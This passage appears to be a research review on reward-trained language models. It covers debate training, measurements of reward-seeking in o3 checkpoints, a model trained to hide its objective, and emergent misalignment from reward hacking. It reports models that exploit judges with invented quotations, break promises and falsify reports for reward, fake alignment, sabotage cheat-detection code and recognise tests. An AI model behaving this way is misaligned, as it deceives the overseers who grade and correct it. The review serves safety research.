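In debate, a critic tries to show the judge what is wrong with an answer before the judge scores it. Kenton and colleagues trained their Gemini performer in two roles. As the solver, it answered a mathematics problem. As the critic, it saw the solution and argued against it in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. A smaller model, the judge, then read the solution and the critique and gave eight verdicts on the answer. If, for example, six verdicts favoured the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge stayed the same throughout, and the correct answers were not used in judging or training.

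| Reward | Best accuracy on new problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.63 |
| Judge after a debate | 74.74 |
| Correct answers | 77.30 |

Debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers (2.11 of 4.67 points). The researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. With the judge alone, the solver was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. Under debate, this behaviour didn't develop, and the judge's accuracy stayed roughly constant for much longer.

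The researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its answer to under 50 words. Adding a round in which the solver replied to the critic then brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. But with the weaker judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and both sides used bold type and capital letters for emphasis.

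The critic is rewarded for winning, which can conflict with being accurate. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length. Even with a limit, it stopped describing correct solutions as correct, although it was prompted to do so. In *RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) also found that solvers became more accurate while critics exploited the judge with false objections. According to Kenton and colleagues, those experiments used easier problems and restricted the models' reasoning, which may explain why the hacking was worse.

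The evidence is also mixed on whether the critic has to learn. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, improved solvers by choosing among several attempts. More rounds of debate made the judge harder to exploit, but optimising the critic as well added no clear benefit. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone. The results may differ because choosing among attempts leaves the solver's weights unchanged, so a frozen critic is less likely to become outdated.

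Debate can correct the teacher's errors because the judge receives an argument it might not have thought of. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate without training the models. Debate improved a combined measure of the judge's accuracy by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and didn't help in the other two. It helped when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them.

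A judge can check a disputed sum more easily than a claim about heart trouble. A judge without medical knowledge may have to trust whichever side sounds more convincing. Kenton and colleagues tested only mathematics, and warn that persuasive but wrong arguments may be harder to reject on subjective questions. They also had to cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of each batch trained the solver, so debate took longer to reach its best accuracy. A developer replacing the prompted judge with a reward model would have to train it to read the critic's argument as well as the answer.

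## Does the performer learn what the teacher values, or how to score well?

A performer can write the same good answer for different reasons, and a reward measures only the answer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. A performer trained on a teacher's judgements could also learn the wrong lesson, and the durability of what it learns would then be a drawback.

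### One answer, three motives

Suppose training has worked, and the performer now answers the chest-pain question by naming the likely cause, stating its confidence and listing the signs of heart trouble. At least three motives could lead to this answer. "Motive" here means what the performer's answers depend on, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

- **The teacher's aim:** the answer depends on what would keep the user safe.
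- **A narrow habit:** the answer depends on a surface feature. For example, the performer lists the signs of heart trouble whenever a question mentions the chest.
- **Approval:** the answer depends on what the performer predicts the teacher will reward. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*.

| Situation | Teacher's aim | Narrow habit | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, as in training | Warns about the heart | Warns | Warns |
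| An aching jaw when climbing stairs | Warns | Doesn't warn | Warns, if it predicts the teacher would reward this |
| Chest pain, with a teacher known to prefer short, confident answers | Warns | Warns | May drop the warning |
| Booking a patient's appointment, with nobody grading | Books an urgent one | Books any free slot | Hard to predict |

If all three motives in the first row produce the same careful answer, that answer gets the same reward whichever motive produced it. Training then makes the answer more likely without strengthening any one motive relative to the others.

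The teacher's mistakes can change this. Suppose the teacher mistakenly scores a confident answer 0.9 and the careful one 0.6. If the KL penalty's weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the confident answer's probability relative to the careful one's by about 20. A performer that predicts the teacher's scores would write the confident answer, while one that follows the teacher's aim wouldn't, so training now favours the performer that predicts scores.

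Adding training questions only partly solves the problem. If the developer adds questions about aching jaws, the narrow habit loses reward and the performer has to learn something broader. But a performer that correctly predicts the teacher's marks gets full reward on the new questions too. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect reward-seeking to be harder to remove than other wrong lessons.

Training could also favour broad motives other than approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that researchers who worry about reward-seeking should consider similar motives that are about as plausible, or more so. For example, a performer might do whatever makes the developer keep the current version of it.

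### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed too. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt wouldn't have worked well, because capable models may recognise such a statement as a test. One model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that presented the grader's preference as fact.

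One new belief isn't enough, though. If a model learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in code and starts using them, it may have concluded that users like them as well. The documents therefore described two authorities with opposite preferences, and a second copy of the model learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}-\log\frac{b}{1-b}$$

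Here $a$ is how often the first copy shows a feature, such as double quotation marks, after learning that the grader prefers it and the other authority prefers the opposite. The second copy learned the reverse, and $b$ is how often it shows the same feature. The logarithms make changes easier to see when the rates are near 0% or 100%. A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other authority's.

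They applied this to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one training run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies, covering three choices of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European laws. Across 14 coding tests, the average pull towards the grader grew over the run in all three pairings that included it. The other three pairings changed much less, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to authorities in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

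The researchers also tested honesty, because quotation marks don't matter much. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

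| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. A second test, in which the model was pressured to falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

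The late checkpoint's 87% rate of breaking promises was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to break promises. Believing that honesty earned reward changed its behavior more, making it mostly honest. A developer who tested it while it held that belief could therefore get a very misleading impression of it. The early checkpoint became more honest under both beliefs, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

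Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models whose motives they knew. They fine-tuned three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. But on three other tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's existing preference for the grader.

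They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 points for the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the work, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note that the smaller shift in Kimi K2.5 matches Redwood's view that this model had learned cheating less deeply.

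These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend more on what it thinks earns reward. But the grader in the documents was an automatic code grader, not a reward model built from a teacher's critiques. The researchers also limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, since a model may reason about graders much more when it writes code than in ordinary chat. A performer that answers medical questions could show a weaker effect.

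The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) attempted a replication on the open model Olmo 3, comparing checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, and didn't find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that every reward-trained model becomes a reward-seeker, though it doesn't refute the o3 result, since it was a course project on a different model.

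### Why varied training could favour approval

A motive spreads during training if the performer already acts on it sometimes and earns more than average when it does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this into a formula for GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of the performer's answers and has an average advantage of $\bar A$, each batch of training changes its log-weight, the logarithm of its relative weight among the alternatives, by

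$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\,p\,\bar A$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant for the training set-up. This resembles the exposure formula of Lyu and colleagues, in which a trick also has to be both common enough and well rewarded. The Beam researchers found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helped to predict its frequency afterwards, but that adding its advantage under the reward made the predictions more accurate.

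The formula helps explain why variety might matter. Suppose that before training, the performer uses a narrow habit in 20% of its answers to each kind of task, with a different habit for each kind. In 0.1% of its answers to any task, it works out what the teacher will reward. Both methods earn the same advantage. If all the training is on one kind of task, it reinforces that habit 200 times as strongly as predicting the teacher's marks. If the developer spreads the same amount of training evenly over 200 kinds, each habit gets a two-hundredth of that reinforcement, while every task still reinforces predicting the marks, so the two are reinforced equally. With more than 200 kinds, training reinforces predicting the marks more than any single habit.

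This calculation is only a sketch, because it holds the starting rates fixed and assumes that practice on one task carries over fully to the others. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more developed toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare. The boundary where it becomes dominant is close to a straight line when the starting rate and the variety of training are both on logarithmic scales. The sketch also gives a straight line, since halving the starting rate of reward-seeking doubles the number of tasks needed.

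Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, a greater variety of environments favours strategies that work in many of them, including reward-seeking.

This is a problem for developers, because varied training also seemed to help good behaviour carry over to unfamiliar tasks. But following the teacher's aim is also a general strategy. If the performer starts out thinking about the user's safety in 5% of its answers and about the teacher's marks in 0.1%, variety should help the first motive more, as long as the teacher rewards both equally. The performer's behaviour before reinforcement learning may therefore matter a lot. The research group Geodesic uses another toy model to illustrate this "rich-get-richer" effect,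 in which strategies that are common early on get more of the reward and become even more common.

These models suggest two checks before training on rewards built from a teacher's critiques: how often the performer already reasons about its marks, and how often the teacher gives higher marks to worse answers. They don't show how often such training produces reward-seeking in practice.

### A model trained to please reward models

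The experiment closest to training on a learned reward is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They first trained a model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of those biases, but left out five. The model exploited those five too, although its training had never rewarded it for doing so. Beyond the specific habits it was trained on, it had learned a general tendency to produce whatever the documents described reward models as rating highly.

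The researchers also trained it to hide this. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who later released a replication of the model, describe the "auditing game" that followed, in which four human teams looked for its hidden objective. The three teams that found it could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. A developer who has trained a performer on a reward model therefore may not discover what the performer has learned through conversation alone.

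In the chest-pain example, suppose the performer has read that medical reward models overrate long lists of rare diseases. It might start adding such lists even if this reward model never rewarded one. In ordinary reward hacking, by contrast, the performer has to find the trick by chance and be rewarded for it.

But Marks and colleagues planted both the knowledge and the objective. Their experiment shows that a model can hold this motive and apply it to new cases, but not that reinforcement learning on a teacher's judgements would create it. A score by itself contains very little information about the teacher, so a performer trained only on scores may have fewer chances to learn what the teacher likes in general. Written critiques spell out the teacher's preferences, which could make it easier for the performer to learn both the teacher's aim and how to please the teacher.

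### When cheating leads to other bad behaviour

Learning to cheat one grader might also change how a performer behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real training tasks that allowed such cheating. One trick was to end the program early with a signal that made the tests appear to pass.

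The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, none of which the training had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Later safety training on chat questions corrected this behavior only in chat.

Three remedies worked:

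1. The researchers could stop the model from cheating in the first place.
2. They could use more varied situations in its safety training.
3. They could tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, which they call *inoculation prompting*.

With the third remedy, the model still cheated almost all the time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This is likely because cheating with permission teaches the model less about what kind of model it is. Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which inoculation prompting still led to some unwanted behaviour.

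The third remedy matters for the comparison between prompts and rewards because the same reward had very different lasting effects depending on the text the model read during training. If the developer of the chest-pain performer suspects that the teacher overrates confidence, they could add an instruction during training to write whatever earns the highest mark, then remove it afterwards. The performer might then connect overconfidence with that instruction rather than with medical advice. The study did not test this, and the performer could still remain overconfident.

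The reward in these experiments came from programming tests, and cheating on a test is easier to recognise as cheating than writing an answer that a reward model overrates. A performer that has drifted into giving longer or more confident answers may never represent this as breaking a rule, in which case the effect on its other behaviour could be much smaller.

### Reasons to expect better lessons

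Useful behaviour learned through reward training often generalises, as Jagadeesh and colleagues found with traits such as truthfulness. OpenAI designed the training conversations to test each trait under pressure, ambiguity or competing incentives, which should make it harder for a model to score well by learning a narrow habit.

Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL*. In GPT-OSS-20B, 100 steps of GRPO improved the model's traits in new subjects, raised its scores on alignment benchmarks and made it more robust to prompts that gave it a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their training data weren't good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

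These gains are evidence that the performer didn't just learn narrow habits, since a habit tied to one subject wouldn't improve behaviour in so many others. They are weaker evidence that it isn't seeking approval, because evaluations are graded too, and a reward-seeker that recognises the test could do well on it. The resistance to harmful prompts is more reassuring, but a performer could resist because it expects graders to reward resistance. To tell whether it is seeking approval, a researcher has to change what it believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

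Training on reasons might also help. If the performer learns that it should mention heart trouble because a missed heart attack can kill, it has a basis for handling the aching jaw. In a 2025 study that came close to testing this, Schoen and colleagues taught o3 to reason from written principles against covert action, such as secretly breaking rules or hiding information. The rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests, but some of the improvement came from the model recognising that it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues also report that this kind of training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. A performer can learn to recite reasons because they earn approval, just as it can learn to give good answers because they do.

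A performer that only reads critiques can have the same problem. In one of Højmark and colleagues' examples, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a stray block of text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. The chemistry model that gave up correct answers after false criticism may also have been following the critic instead of the evidence. A performer with unchanged weights stops adapting to a particular critic once the critique is gone, but a trained performer may keep doing so.

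A model can also learn to seek approval without being trained on a reward. Højmark and colleagues made their grader-pleasing model entirely with supervised fine-tuning. They collected answers in which a model had sided with the grader, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing the grader looked like its own goal, and trained a copy of the model on the results. A developer who fine-tunes a performer on revised answers could accidentally do something similar if the revisions include reasoning such as "the reviewer will want a warning here". It would be safer to keep only revisions that give the medical reason for the warning.
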